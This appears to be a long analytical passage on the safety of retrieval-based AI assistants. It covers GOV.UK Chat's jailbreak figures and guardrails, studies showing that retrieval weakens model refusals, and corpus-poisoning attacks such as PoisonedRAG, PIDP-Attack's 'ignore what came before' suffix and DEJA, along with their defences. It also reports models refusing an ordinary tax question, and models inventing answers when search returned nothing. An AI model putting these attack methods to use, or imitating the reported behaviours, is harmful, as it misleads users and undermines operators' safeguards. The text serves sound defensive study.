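Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁸ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.59%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a quick way to get nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here 3/508 is also about 0.59%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of 508 failures in a row would have been less than 5%.

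The result is therefore consistent with a success rate of zero, but also with one success in every 200 attempts. The difference matters once many people use the service. In the first seven weeks after the assistant's quiet release in the app, users asked more than 15,000 questions. If they attempted jailbreaks as often as the pilot users did, they made about 290 attempts. At a success rate of 0.59%, one or two of those would have worked.

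The bound also depends on how the team identified jailbreak attempts, which the Government Digital Service does not explain. The obvious method is to count the questions that the input guardrail rejected. If the team did that, a perfect score was guaranteed, because the system blocks every question the guardrail rejects. Any attack that got past the guardrail would have been recorded as an ordinary question.

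Other checks may have caught some of these. In the web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand, about 5% of the total, and the team also uses automated monitoring to flag possible safety problems for human review. But if ten successful attacks went unnoticed, the true rate would be 10 in 518, or 1.9%, more than three times the calculated bound.

It is also unclear what the team would have counted as a successful jailbreak. The Government Digital Service describes jailbreaking as tricking the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, whereas DSIT uses the term for any output outside the assistant's intended use. A harmless poem about value added tax would count under DSIT's definition but probably not under the Government Digital Service's.

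The attempts were also probably not independent, since a guardrail that stops one version of an attack will probably stop a reworded one. If the 508 attempts were variations on 50 ideas, the evidence would be closer to 50 independent trials, for which the upper bound is about 6%.

Combining the pilots also mixes results from different systems. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported that the web version used GPT-4o, while the app version used Claude, as the released service does. The team has not published how many jailbreak attempts each version faced. If the attempts were spread in proportion to the questions, the app version faced only about 51, and the upper bound for that version, which is the closest to the one now in use, would again be about 6%.

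The most important reservation is that the people who tried a jailbreak had little reason to persist after a refusal or two. The web pilot reached users through links on 30 business support pages, including those on setting up a business and searching for a trade mark, and most of these users presumably wanted to know about tax or trade marks.

AISI's specialists do persist, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how its red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model after about six hours. Computer Weekly reported AISI's finding that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system it had examined. However, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works against a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours. These tests do not give a success rate for attacks on GOV.UK Chat,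 whose router and guardrails add further obstacles. They do show that success can depend heavily on an attacker's time and skill, which the 508 casual attempts barely tested.

Pilot users may have failed to produce jailbreaks where internal testers had succeeded in 2024 because the guardrails had improved, because the pilot users were weaker attackers, or both. AISI's favourable assessment in 2025 suggests that the guardrails did improve. To find out how much of the change this explains, the team would have to give the same skilled testers the old and new versions and publish both success rates.

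### Refusals and delays

An operator could stop every jailbreak by refusing every question, so a block rate means little without the number of legitimate questions the assistant refuses. In *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers paid particular attention to false positives, which are harmless answers that the guardrail blocks. They were willing to let some inappropriate answers through during a closed pilot.

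Even a low rate of wrongful blocking affects many people, because nearly all users are honest. The pilots produced 26,000 questions besides the 508 jailbreak attempts. A guardrail that wrongly blocked 1% of them would block 260 legitimate questions, about a third of everything it blocked if it also caught every attack. At 5%, it would wrongly block 1,300, more than twice the number of attacks.

The Government Digital Service has not published a false positive rate for the guardrails, but it reports that the assistant answers 88% of questions within its scope. The guardrails account for at most part of the other 12%, because some of those questions were too ambiguous to answer with confidence. The team has taught the assistant to ask for clarification in such cases.

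In *Government launches AI chatbot*, Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer organisation Which?, describes trying the released version. When she asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate, the assistant replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, it replied that its response had not met its content guidelines because the answer might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. It suggested that she rephrase the question, but still refused to answer when she did.

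The third message suggests that the model had written an answer and the output guardrail had then blocked it. The question is ordinary, and GOV.UK has pages about inheritance tax, but the government does not want its assistant to recommend particular steps to individual people. Telling the user what went wrong helps an honest person rephrase the question, but it helps an attacker just as much by showing which check to get around.

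Guardrails also slow the answers, because each one adds another call to a language model. In the pilots an answer took 10.7 seconds on average, partly because newer models were more accurate but slower. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Many chatbots reduce the wait by streaming, which means showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. Streaming also tested well with GOV.UK Chat's users, but the Government Digital Service says it would require a substantial redesign of the guardrails.

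The output guardrail needs a complete answer, so an operator has to choose between a slower answer and a less thorough check. If the assistant streams its words straight to the screen, the user may read a prohibited paragraph before the check finds it. Checking one sentence at a time would take many more model calls and could miss instructions that are harmful only as a whole. The input guardrail causes less trouble because the system could run it while the retriever is searching.

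### Since the app release

The assistant became available to app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that more than 7,800 people had used it between those dates. It also said that AISI and other security experts had carried out safety checks before the release, but it gave no new count of jailbreak attempts. The pilots therefore remain the main public evidence on how well the guardrails work, even though the service's potential audience is now much larger. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) put the number of registered app users at 563,000 in May 2026.

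The government also plans to extend what the assistant does. Cummings (2026), in *GOV.UK app*, wrote in July that her team was exploring agentic AI to help people complete tasks. If the assistant begins to submit forms or read personal records, a successful attack could do more harm than an embarrassing answer. The assistant might also read text from outside GOV.UK's publishing system, which would make planted instructions a more serious threat.

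## The Bloomberg experiment: retrieval can weaken refusals

Researchers at Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, found that an assistant working from harmless documents, as GOV.UK Chat does, can be much less safe than the model inside it would be on its own. Nobody had tampered with their documents, and their main test used harmful questions without any jailbreak technique.

### Eleven models, with and without documents

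An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put more than 5,000 harmful questions from sixteen safety categories to eleven language models. They compared each model's answers with and without retrieved documents. They retrieved the documents from Wikipedia using BM25, an older method that scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A judge model classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

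Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with retrieval. A test without retrieval would have given the model a nearly perfect safety score.

Retrieval also changed the kinds of harmful question on which the models tended to fail, so an operator cannot assume that a model will stay safe with retrieval on the kinds it handles well alone. The models' safety ranking changed less, and those that were safest alone were generally among the safest with retrieval.

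Judging errors could explain the whole rise in Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers only if the judge model wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers written with retrieval and almost none of those written without it. Judge models do make mistakes, and an answer that quotes an encyclopedia article on explosives may look more dangerous than it is. But if the judge caught every unsafe answer and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless answers written with retrieval, the true unsafe rate would be about 4.4%, still many times the rate without retrieval.

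### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues found that 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe. Wikipedia does describe weapons, frauds and poisons, so a search could give the model dangerous information, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason retrieval weakened refusals.

That figure alone is not conclusive, because a question can retrieve several documents. If each question retrieved five, and the unsafe ones were distributed at random, about 24% of questions would retrieve at least one unsafe document. As stronger evidence, An and colleagues found that a model that was safe on its own could produce unsafe answers even when the documents were safe.

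They also considered how well each model used documents. A model that cannot find an answer in the text it receives may look safe only because it reads poorly, and it would become more dangerous as its reading improved. But reading ability alone does not explain why safe documents lead to unsafe answers, since those documents should contain nothing dangerous.

The remaining explanation is the model's own knowledge. The models were instructed to answer from the documents, but they sometimes added what they had learned in training. An and colleagues suggest that a harmless passage on a dangerous subject can prompt a model to recall harmful information it would otherwise withhold. If so, the instruction to use only the documents, which GOV.UK Chat also relies on, is a weak safeguard.

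Newer models can still fall back on their own knowledge when a search returns nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that can decline to return results when it has no good answer. When it declined, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from memory instead of telling the user that they could not answer. The questions in that experiment were unanswerable, not harmful, so it did not test whether models refuse harmful requests.

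### Jailbreaks built for a bare model

An and colleagues also found that existing red-teaming methods were less effective on models with retrieval than on the models alone. This is consistent with their main result because plain questions and jailbreaks can fail for different reasons. For example, an automatically optimised string is tuned to one arrangement of text. Retrieval adds several pages of new material to the model's input, which can make the string less effective. The string may also become part of the search query and change which documents the search returns.

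A later result is consistent with this. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used PAIR, the program that rewrites a prompt after each refusal, to attack both models and scientific research agents built on them. PAIR succeeded in 56% of attempts against GPT-5.2 alone and 36% against CACTUS, an agent that runs on the same model.

A tester who reuses old jailbreaks may therefore conclude that retrieval has made the assistant safer, when the attacks may just be poorly suited to an assistant that uses retrieval.

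### Does the answer have to be in the documents?

In the Bloomberg experiment, the retriever selected the documents each model saw, so their content varied from question to question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), the researchers chose the documents. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. In the four test conditions, the models received no documents, a set including one that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents.

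The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

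Supplying the answer had by far the largest effect, and the documents were ordinary Wikipedia articles. This suggests another reading of the Bloomberg result, that some of its "safe" documents may also have contained answers to the harmful questions. A judge could reasonably mark an article on the history of a weapon as safe even though it contains the detail that a harmful question asks for.

Because a correct answer is not always harmful, Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three judge models rate the answers for harm and took the majority verdict. With documents on the same topic, three of the five models were about as harmful as before or less so, while Phi-4 became slightly more harmful and Qwen clearly more harmful. When asked about a chemical weapon, Qwen refused if it had no documents. With documents on the topic, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then supplied one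 anyway, which is the behaviour the Bloomberg team had proposed. With random documents, it also noted that the answer was missing but did not supply one.

The judges agreed only moderately, with pairs scoring between 0.47 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The broad trends were similar whichever judge was used, so the large effect of including the answer is fairly secure. The smaller differences between models are less certain, especially because each model went through the questions only once.

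The experiment also distinguishes between a model declining because the request is dangerous and declining because the documents do not contain the answer. A simple refusal count would combine the two. With random documents, more of the refusals were of the second kind, which protects the operator only until someone adds a document that contains the answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected that models better at using documents to answer innocent questions would also answer more of the harmful ones. They found the opposite, a correlation of −0.70. With only five models, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five, so the role of reading ability remains unclear.

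### Pages that warn against the act

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a larger effect from the topic alone. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, ranging from those that argued against the act to those that would help someone carry it out. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

Eight open models averaged 1.80 with no page, 2.91 with the most helpful pages, and 2.25 even with pages that opposed the act. In one case, a page of fire-evacuation instructions led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. When the researchers masked the words specific to the dangerous subject in a page but left its argument against the act in place, models went back to refusing.

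The wording of the requests might have caused some of this, because the models with a page were told to open it and answer from it. But when the researchers repeated the test with the same wording but pages on unrelated subjects, the average fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. This is good evidence that the subject of the page matters.

The average was also higher when the model fetched the page itself after reading the harmful request (2.66) than when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt (2.47). Nawal and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to refuse a task once it has started on it by fetching a page. An ordinary RAG assistant is closer to the pasted version, because the system searches before the model does anything. An assistant that decides when to search may be more vulnerable.

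### Search assistants and research agents

Several teams have found weaker refusals in systems that run their own searches. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests on its own and 85% when it could search Wikipedia. On another set, its refusal rate fell from 75% to between 57% and 68%, depending on the search system.

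Instructions to consider ethics and safety usually restored some of the lost refusals. But in one of the Wikipedia tests, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell further, from 85% to 76%, after the researchers added them.

In a separate test on Llama 3.2, a single retrieved document produced most of the effect. Retrieving more documents, or searching more accurately, changed little. Yu and colleagues concluded that the damage is largely independent of what the documents contain. That is hard to accept, because the effect disappeared in both later experiments when the documents were unrelated. The results may differ because even a mediocre search for a harmful question returns pages on roughly the right subject, so varying the accuracy of the search did not test whether the subject mattered.

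Agents that plan and write long reports show larger changes, but retrieval is only one difference between them and a bare model. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B inside a research agent and counted any answer without certain refusal phrases as a success for the attacker. The success rate rose from 7% for the bare model to 49% for the agent.

Counting phrases can exaggerate the rise. For Qwen2.5-72B inside the agent, the count gave 77%, whereas a judge model that assessed whether the answers were refusals gave 10%. The judge also found a rise for every model, so only the size of the rise is in doubt.

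Chen and colleagues also looked for causes other than retrieval. Telling a model that it was a planner or a writing assistant raised the success rate from about 10% to between 13% and 22%. Giving it a concrete task in that role, derived from the harmful question, raised the rate to between 51% and 76%. Much of the increase apparently comes from dividing a request into professional-sounding tasks.

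Training can reverse the effect. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and up to three times as often after further training that rewarded only accuracy. They then trained the agents on ordinary and harmful questions together, rewarding safe, useful answers and penalising dangerous search queries. Harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of the agent trained for accuracy alone. The weakness therefore seems to be a case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and his co-authors described, caused by safety training that did not include retrieval rather than by retrieval itself.

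### Newer and stronger models

Most of these experiments used small open models, partly because providers of commercial models restrict such tests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out because their questions would have broken the terms of service. The models in the Bloomberg experiment date from 2024, and developers have had time to improve safety training since.

Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of opposing pages on six stronger models, with mixed results. Scores on the five-point scale rose for all six, but the increases for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet were less than 0.1, too small to matter much in practice, and most of their answers were still refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61, more than the average increase for open models.

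*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. On all three sets of harmful requests, every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher when it could use tools. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 13.6% without tools, the lowest of any model, to 18.1% with them. The tools included more than search, so the results are evidence of a wider weakness, not a direct repeat of the Bloomberg experiment.

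Some of the science agents provide counter-evidence. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports that when harmful requests were put directly, the attack success rate was 2.7% for GPT-6-Luna alone and 1.3% for DrugAgent, an agent that runs on it. But DrugAgent explicitly refused only 8.7% of the requests, compared with 46.0% for the model alone. A tester who counted refusals would have called the agent far less safe, although it gave fewer harmful answers. Yu and colleagues' refusal rates have the same problem, but they also found lower scores when a judge rated the harmfulness of the answers.

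The effect has therefore outlasted the 2024 models, but its size varies greatly and some systems do not show it. Researchers also do not agree on its cause. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that it is still unclear which parts of an agent's context make the agent comply with requests that the same model refuses in a chat.

### Why a model's safety score does not transfer

A developer usually measures a model's safety by sending it harmful questions directly. An operator who builds an assistant on that model changes the text it receives, and the change depends on the operator's own documents. The rate of harmful answers becomes a weighted average:

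P(harmful answer) = Σ P(kind of document retrieved) × P(harmful answer, given that kind)

If a correct answer to a harmful question counts as harmful, the results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the rate of harmful answers depends on what the search finds. Suppose two assistants built on this model receive the same questions. In the first, the search finds the answer for 2% of the questions, related documents for 18%, and irrelevant ones for 80%, so the expected rate is about 1.8%. In the second, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%, and the expected rate is about 10.9%. The model without retrieval scored 6.4%, which is too high for the first assistant and too low for the second. The search shares are invented, but an operator can measure the real ones.

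This also limits what the Bloomberg result implies for a specialised assistant. A question about explosives would retrieve only irrelevant text from a bank's product documents, which might well make the answer safer. But an operator's documents often cover its most sensitive subjects best. The bank may have staff training that explains how criminals launder money so that employees can recognise it, and the experiments with opposing pages suggest that the training's disapproving tone would offer little protection.

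The Bloomberg assistants had no guardrails, but deployed assistants usually have them. When Nawal and colleagues put a filter on the finished answers, 5.1% were still harmful with retrieval and 3.6% without it. The filter also had a false-positive rate of 21–25%, which few operators would accept. When the same filter model checked the documents in advance, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act. It did better when given the request and the page together, intercepting 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page, interception fell to 35.0%.

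Operators need to test the finished assistant, with its own corpus, retriever, system prompt and guardrails in place. Asking the bare model the same questions shows how much the rest of the system strengthens or weakens refusals. Some of the questions should be ones the corpus can answer, because the assistant may refuse the others only for lack of information. The documents affect the result, so a large addition to the corpus is a reason to repeat the test even if the model has not changed.

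## PoisonedRAG: planted documents that produce false answers

The documents in the Bloomberg experiment were ordinary Wikipedia articles. Someone who can add text to the corpus can do more targeted damage by choosing a question and making the assistant give a particular false answer. The planted text only has to state the falsehood and doesn't need to include any instructions.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted only five short texts per question in collections of millions of texts, and the assistant usually gave the false answer they had chosen. Later researchers have used this attack as the standard comparison for their own attacks.

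### Two conditions for a planted text

The attacker picks a target question and a target answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the corpus and cannot inspect or query the model that writes the answers. The attacker can only add a few texts to the corpus for each question.

For *M* target questions, the attacker wants the set of planted texts Γ that maximises

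(1/*M*) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(*Qᵢ*, top-*k*(*Qᵢ*, *D* ∪ Γ)) = *Rᵢ* ]

*D* is the genuine corpus, *Qᵢ* is a target question and *Rᵢ* is the false answer to it. The retriever selects the chunks top-*k*(*Qᵢ*, *D* ∪ Γ) from the genuine and planted texts together. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

An attacker who can see neither the corpus nor the model cannot solve this problem directly. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced it with two conditions for each planted text, which the survey by Mu and colleagues also uses. The retrieval condition requires the text to rank in the top *k* for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the text is its only context. A text that produces the false answer on its own will probably still influence the model when other chunks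 are present.

The conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would rank very high, but it contains no false answer. A fluent false passage might convince the model and still rank below the genuine documents. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text *P* by joining two parts:

*P* = *S* ⊕ *I*

Part *I* supports the false answer, and part *S* raises the document's similarity to the question. PoisonedRAG generated *I* first, by asking GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words. It then checked whether a model reading only that passage gave the false answer, and asked for a new passage if it did not. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

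How the attacker writes *S* depends on what they know about the retriever. In the "black-box" setting they can neither inspect nor query it, so they use the target question itself as *S*, since no text is closer to a question than the question. In the "white-box" setting they have the retriever's parameters. This is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. The attacker can then search for the wording that scores best:

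*S* = argmax over *S′* of sim( *f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*S′* ⊕ *I*) )

Here *f*_Q and *f*_T are the models that turn questions and texts into embeddings. The search starts from the question and swaps tokens to raise the score. It took about 26 seconds per text and often left the opening garbled.

### An example with five chunks

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the interest rate on its one-year savings account, and the retriever returns five chunks. The best genuine chunks score 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.67. The first two give the correct rate of 4%, and the others describe different accounts. An attacker plants five chunks that give the rate as 7%, and they score 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86.

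These scores are invented, but the last column of the table comes from the technical report *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which gives black-box success rates for different numbers of planted texts among the five retrieved. Its questions came from Natural Questions, a standard dataset of questions answerable from Wikipedia.

| Planted chunks | Genuine chunks still in the top five | Rates the model reads | Measured success rate |
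|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.67 | 4% twice | – |
| 1 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71 | 7% once, 4% twice | 48% |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 | 7% twice, 4% twice | 76% |
| 3 | 0.84, 0.80 | 7% three times, 4% twice | 84% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 7% four times, 4% once | 90% |
| 5 | none | 7% five times | 100% |

Each planted chunk pushes out the lowest-scoring genuine chunk, so the chunks with the correct rate are removed last. The attack can work even while they remain. In the experiment, a single planted text among four genuine ones produced the false answer for nearly half of the questions.

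With several planted texts, the success rate is no longer a single product of a retrieval probability and a generation probability. It becomes a sum over the number *j* of planted chunks that reach the model:

attack success rate = Σⱼ P(*j* planted chunks in the top *k*) × P(false answer, given *j*)

An operator can therefore reduce the attack's success rate either by keeping planted chunks out of the top *k* or by making the model less likely to base its answer on the ones that get in.

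### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections. Natural Questions has 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and its questions require facts from more than one passage. MS-MARCO has 8.8 million texts from the web. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a false answer to each. Without an attack, the assistant answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly.

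They then planted five texts and retrieved five chunks per question. Across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of Llama 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 88–97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 93–99% from HotpotQA and 89–96% from MS-MARCO. With two other retrievers, the rates ranged from 83% to 100%.

Knowing the retriever helped attackers surprisingly little. With PaLM 2, the white-box attack did no better than the black-box attack on any of the three collections, so an operator gains little protection by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

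Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone succeeded 3% of the time, although the retriever selected essentially all of them. The false passages alone succeeded 69% of the time, and the two parts together 97%. Replacing the false passages with an instruction to give the false answer had a 62% success rate. On HotpotQA, the false passages succeeded every time without the copied question.

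PoisonedRAG's automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any reply that contained the false answer. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 once replied that John Williams had written it in an alternate universe, but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber had, and this counted as a success. When the researchers marked the replies by hand, GPT-4's black-box success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

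A larger corpus did not weaken the attack. The black-box attack succeeded on 94–100% of the questions against a chatbot with 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, because the planted texts compete only with the few chunks closest to the question. Two more elaborate designs, which check the retrieved passages before relying on them, lowered the rate only to 73–87%, because they mainly check for relevance and the planted texts are relevant. The rate was lower, at 52–72%, against an agent that searched repeatedly.

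The planted texts also had almost no effect on other questions. The retriever returned a black-box text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

Most of these models date from 2023. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on eight open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It succeeded on 80–100% of questions from Natural Questions, 90–100% from HotpotQA and 77–94% from MS-MARCO, so the newer models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

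### Getting into the corpus and foreseeing the question

The main objection to these results is that the experiments assume the hardest part of the attack has already succeeded. Zou and colleagues added the texts directly to their own copies of the collections. A real attacker must first get the texts into the operator's corpus, and also know what someone will ask.

The first requirement multiplies the success rate by another probability:

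P(false answer) = P(the texts enter the corpus) × attack success rate

The first factor is close to zero for an outsider attacking GOV.UK Chat, but much higher for one attacking an assistant that draws on public sources. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which its authors considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Volunteers remove many false edits, but an operator who copies the site before a false edit is removed keeps that edit until the next copy. An attacker can also publish a website for a search-based assistant to find, and an employee may already have permission to edit the company's internal documents.

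*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question, which makes it easier to carry out and harder to notice. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that their attack, AuthChain, was more successful and harder to detect than earlier attacks across six models.

To meet the second requirement, the attacker has to guess what people will want to know, but not their exact wording. Zou and colleagues tested rewording as a defence by having GPT-4 rephrase each target question in five ways and running the searches with the new versions. The black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of the reworded questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 79% from MS-MARCO. It is easy to guess that people will ask about a bank's interest rates, but much harder to guess a question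 about one customer's circumstances.

Other attacks target more than one question. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to manipulate the opinions an assistant expresses on a whole topic. Some attacks are designed to make an assistant refuse every question that contains a chosen word. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested three of these refusal attacks on Natural Questions and measured success rates of 99%, 35% and 0%. All three required access to the retriever's parameters, and the most successful also required knowledge of the corpus.

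PIDP-Attack combines prompt injection with corpus poisoning, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the user's question. The attacker chooses a question and plants passages that support a false answer to it. They then append this question to whatever the user types, along with an instruction to ignore what came before. This suffix moves the query's embedding towards the planted passages, so the retriever selects them and the model answers the attacker's question instead of the user's. With five planted passages, the attack succeeded in 98% of attempts on average. On Natural Questions, its success rate matched PoisonedRAG's on one model and was 4 to 16 percentage points higher on the other seven.

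In exchange, the attacker must be able to alter queries on their way to the assistant, for example through a compromised browser plug-in or an intermediate server. Someone with that much access might also be able to alter the answers, without planting any documents. The attack is also easy to notice. A user who asks about childcare and receives the name of a film director will realise that something is wrong, but Wang and colleagues count this as a success because the reply contains the attacker's chosen answer. PIDP-Attack therefore only partly answers the objection. It could show every user the same advertisement or link, but it is poorly suited to making someone believe a false answer to their own question.

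### When the corpus holds more correct text

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 poisoning attacks under the same conditions. They used five standard question sets and two expanded versions of each, which they made by adding more texts containing the correct answers.

The additions greatly weakened the attacks. On Natural Questions, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions with the original corpus and 11% with the medium expansion. On HotpotQA, its success rate fell from 81% to 20%. The attack that held up best, a variant of CorruptRAG, fell from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions and from 99% to 47% on HotpotQA.

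Part of the reason is that the added texts competed for places in the top *k*. The retrieval score for PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions fell from 0.96 to 0.48. The chunks retrieved alongside the planted ones had probably also become more informative. Many of the genuine chunks in the original collections may be related to the question without answering it, like the three about other accounts in the savings example. More of them contradict the planted text in the expanded versions.

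The attack is much harder to carry out against a fact that appears on dozens of pages in the corpus than against one that appears only once, such as the fee for an unusual service. An operator could add redundant passages for its most sensitive facts, but it would have to update all of them whenever a fact changed.

Many retrievers calculate similarity with the dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the embeddings' lengths, so a chunk can raise its score by having a longer embedding. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found the dot product particularly vulnerable because it gives an attacker more room for optimisation. The results from Zou and colleagues support this only weakly. Switching to cosine similarity lowered the white-box success rate on MS-MARCO from 90% to 83%, but did not lower it on the other two collections.

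Attacks written for a simple RAG system often also worked on more complicated ones, including agents and systems that retrieve images. They were less successful in conversations with several turns, and much less successful in systems that determine when to search, because a planted text has no effect unless the system retrieves it.

### Answers that are useless without being false

An attacker may want to make an assistant useless rather than wrong. Earlier "jamming" attacks do this by planting a document that makes the model refuse to answer or say it does not know. Operators can find these failures by searching logs for refusals.

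Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible version in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which they call a soft failure. The assistant replies fluently and stays on the subject, but never commits to an answer. For example, when asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", it discusses the song and then cites invented disagreements between sources as a reason not to answer. The attack exploits the caution that developers train models to express when evidence conflicts.

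Their method, DEJA, plants one document per question. The document opens with the question, continues with a passage that keeps its similarity score high and introduces the supposed uncertainty, and ends with the text that provokes the evasion. DEJA writes several versions of this ending, and a language model scores how useful the resulting answers are. DEJA then revises and combines the versions whose scores are closest to a target for vagueness. The target score is not very low, because an answer with no content would look like a refusal.

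In tests on general, multi-step and financial questions, more than 79% of the attacks produced a soft failure, and fewer than 15% produced an open refusal. The documents also worked on commercial models from other developers without further adjustment. These rates are less certain than those for false answers, because judging whether an answer is too vague to be useful is more subjective than judging whether it names the wrong person.

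A user who receives such an answer will probably assume that the documents don't cover the question. To detect the attack, an operator could regularly ask a set of questions that the corpus is known to answer and check that the replies still contain the expected facts. This would also catch false answers, but only for the questions in the set.

### Defences and what they assume

Defences against poisoning have to address how text enters the corpus, which chunks reach the model, or how the model combines them. Separating instructions from data, as the defences in the LLMail-Inject competition attempt to do, does not help against poisoning.

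The most direct defence is to control who may write to the corpus, as GOV.UK Chat does. This does not protect against an authorised writer who is malicious or careless, or against an attacker who takes over a writer's account. It also cannot protect an assistant whose purpose is to search the open web.

When an operator cannot stop outsiders from contributing text, it helps to keep a record of each chunk's provenance, meaning where it came from and who last changed it. The operator can then rank trusted sources higher, hold recent edits for review, and remove everything from a source found to be hostile. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of new passages. Their results suggest that catching even some of the planted texts would help on a corpus like MS-MARCO, where their attack succeeded about 30% of the time with one planted passage and more than 90% with five. Provenance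 works only if the record is accurate and the source is a good guide to whether a text is true. Wikipedia is generally reliable, for example, but knowing that a passage came from there is not enough to identify a false edit made that morning.

Filters look for texts that seem abnormal. Zou and colleagues tried removing exact duplicates, but this had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. A filter for near-duplicates might catch the black-box texts, because those for one question all begin with the same words. But an attacker could vary the openings, and the results with reworded questions suggest that many of the texts would still rank highly.

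They also tried perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log P(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how hard each token in a text is to predict from those before it, so garbled text scores high. A perplexity filter therefore relies on planted text being badly written. The black-box texts consisted of an ordinary question followed by fluent prose, so any threshold low enough to catch most of them would also have removed a large share of the genuine documents. The white-box texts, which had garbled openings, were only slightly easier to detect.

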